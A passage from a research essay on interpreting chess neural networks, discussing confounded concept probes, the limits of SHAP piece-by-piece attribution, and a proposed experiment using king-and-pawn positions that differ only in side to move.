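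There seems to be no published test of the rule's effect on endgame play. The effect might be small, since 20% of a very large number of games still includes many endings, and Leela made few mistakes in simple endings in Haque's tests. The most direct check would be to train two copies of a network, one with resignation and one without, and compare how they convert the same won positions.

### Concepts that cannot change alone

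Even with comparable labels, it can be hard to tell which concept a network is responding to. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe may detect a confounder, something correlated with the concept, and that testing on new positions will not reveal this if the correlation holds there too. Changing the concept while keeping everything else the same could address this, but it is often impossible, as their example of a pinned queen shows.

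Put a White king on e1, a White queen on e4 and a Black rook on e8, with nothing else on the file and Black to move. The rook pins the queen and can capture it. Suppose a researcher wants to make the queen safe without changing any other concept:

- Moving the queen off the file exposes the White king to the rook. With Black to move, the position is now illegal as well.
- Removing the rook ends the pin and changes the material.
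- Placing a pawn on e6 blocks the capture, but it also ends the pin and adds a piece.
- Moving the king off the file ends the pin and leaves the queen open to capture.

The piece that pins a queen also attacks it, so "pinned" and "open to capture" are linked by definition. The only exceptions are positions where something else stops that piece from moving, which would require another change.

McGrath and colleagues consider changing the activations instead of the board. This would test whether the network uses whatever the probe detected, but it might put the network into a state that no real position produces, where the later layers might compute nonsense. Changing the training data has side effects too. When Pálsson and Björnsson removed positions in which only one side had a pair of knights, the retrained network overvalued the second knight instead of ignoring it.

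### Taking pieces off the board

Some explanations deliberately use positions that could not arise in a game. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) divides an engine's evaluation among the pieces using SHAP, a general method for attributing a model's output to its inputs. In effect, the paper's method starts with only the two kings, adds the other pieces in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes White's chance of winning.

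In one example, White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and White is to move. The engine rates the position as equal. The method gives each rook +0.28 and the queen −0.56, which cancel out. But removing the rook on e4 lowers White's chance by only 0.22, from 0.50 to 0.28. Spinnato warns that a piece's score is an average over many boards and does not predict what would happen if the piece disappeared. The rook on e4 also blocks the queen's attack on White's king, so its score combines the value of a rook with the value of keeping White out of check.

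The method works especially poorly for king-and-pawn endings. An engine cannot evaluate a board without a king, so the kings never receive a score. In the example with kings on e5 and e7 and a pawn on e4, only the pawn can be scored. If the engine's evaluations were perfect, the pawn would get +0.50 with Black to move, because White wins, and 0 with White to move, because the game is a draw. The method would therefore attribute the effect of the opposition entirely to the pawn, even though the pawn is on the same square in both cases.

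Removing a piece can also make a position illegal. Spinnato's program then switches the side to move, and if the position is still illegal, it counts it as a draw. Switching the turn changes the evaluation only a little in many middlegames, but in an ending it can reverse the result. Spinnato presents the scores as a teaching aid, and they may well help a player notice a strong bishop or a trapped rook, but they are poor evidence about whether an engine has learned a technique.

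### A matched experiment

Changing only whose turn it is avoids much of this entanglement. The pieces stay on the same squares, so every concept that depends only on their arrangement is unchanged. No published study appears to have compared structural and procedural concepts using pairs of positions that differ only in whose turn it is. The closest is *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, which had several baselines and a placebo but examined only a structural concept.

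A tablebase can sort king-and-pawn positions into four kinds of pair:

| White king, White pawn, Black king | White to move | Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| e5, e4, e7 | Draw | White wins |
| e5, e4, e8 | White wins | Draw |
| e6, e4, e8 | White wins | White wins |
| e4, e5, e6 | Draw | Draw |

The first two kinds are the most useful, and the researcher should use equal numbers of each. Half the positions with a given side to move are then wins, so the turn alone does not predict the result. The arrangement alone does not predict it either, because each arrangement appears once as a win and once as a draw, so a probe has to combine the two. The other two kinds are useful for checking that the probe does not predict a change of result whenever the turn changes.

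The probe's score would be the share of pairs in which it rates the won position above the drawn one. If the input shows the board from White's side, a linear probe on that input computes

*s* = (a weight for each piece on its square) + *u*(side to move).

The first part is the same for both positions in a pair, so the difference between their scores is always *u*(Black) − *u*(White). If this is positive, the probe gets every pair of the first kind right and every pair of the second kind wrong, and vice versa if it is negative, so it scores exactly 50% in both cases.

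That guarantee does not hold for networks whose input shows the board from the mover's side, such as AlphaZero and the network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026). Changing the turn then changes most of the inputs, and the probe can use separate weights for the two versions, so the researcher has to measure the input baseline. AlphaZero's usual input also includes the seven previous positions, which the researcher would have to invent. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied would be simpler to use because its input is a single position.

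The rest of the experiment would go as follows:

1. **Prepare the positions.** Discard any pair in which changing the turn makes a position illegal. Keep both positions of a pair, and their mirror images, together in either the training set or the test set. The king-and-pawn ending may not have enough cases of mutual zugzwang, in which case the researcher can add other small endings and balance each one separately.
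2. **Build structural pairs for comparison.** With White's king on e6 and a pawn on e4, moving Black's king from e8 to d8 breaks the line-up of the kings, but White wins in both positions whoever is to move. The structure changes here and the result does not. The researcher should use as many of these pairs as of the others, and balance them so that no single king square gives the answer away.
3. **Train the same probe on both sets.** Compare its scores with those from the input, from an untrained network and from the coin-toss labels for king placements.
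4. **Intervene.** Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to form hypotheses, and then testing these by intervention. The layers where the probe succeeds are natural places to start.
5. **Make the network play.** Count an ending as won only if the network wins it against every defence.

For the intervention, White can be to move in every position, which avoids turning the board round. The earlier pair with White's king on e3 and pawn on d3 would work, because the winning king move is to d4 when Black's king is on d6 and to e4 when it is on e6. The researcher would copy the output of one component, such as an attention head, from the second position into the first. If the component helps the network take the opposition, the network's preference should shift from d4 towards e4.

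The placebo would copy the same component from a position where Black's king has moved about as far but d4 is still the winning move. Both edits give the network a mixture of two boards, so if the mixture alone disrupts its play, the placebo should disrupt it too. For the structural pairs, the same procedure would test whether changing how the kings line up affects any output that should depend on it.

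In the last step, a program would apply the retrograde check for complete strategies to the network's own moves. This takes little computation in such a small ending, because the network has to choose a move only once in each position. Testing the network in games against a single defender would be too lenient, as it was for Garrido Merchán's rook network. Counting mistakes would not be enough, because one mistake in a position that many wins pass through can spoil them all. The researcher could treat a safe promotion as a win, so that a failure to mate with the queen does not count against the king-and-pawn technique.

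### What each outcome would mean

| Result probe beats its baselines | Edit beats the placebo | Network wins against every defence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The network can tell won from drawn, and the edited component helps it choose the right king move |
| Yes | Yes | No | The component affects the move, but the technique is incomplete |
| Yes | No | Yes | The verdict is readable, but the moves depend on other components |
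| Yes | No | No | The network can judge the ending but cannot play it |
| No | Yes | Yes | The component guides the king without a verdict that the probe can read |
| No | No | Yes | The method is in a form these tests miss, or spread over many memorised cases |
| No | No | No | The network probably has not learned the ending |

The remaining combination, in which only the edit succeeds, would suggest a fragment of technique.

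The structural pairs are needed to interpret a failure. If the network loses won endings, and the probe and edit fail on the result pairs but succeed on the structural ones, there is good evidence that it has learned the structure but not the procedure. If the network wins every ending and the probe and edit still fail on the result pairs, the probe and edit are more likely to be at fault. If they fail on both sets of pairs, the experiment provides little evidence about the difference between the two kinds of knowledge.

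Even the results in the first row would not prove that the network looks ahead, because a learned rule for responding to the enemy king's moves could produce them. They also would not show whether the network has one mechanism or many. To investigate that, the researcher could repeat the edit with the pawn on other files and ranks, and in positions where the pawn can outrun the enemy king and the opposition should therefore matter little.
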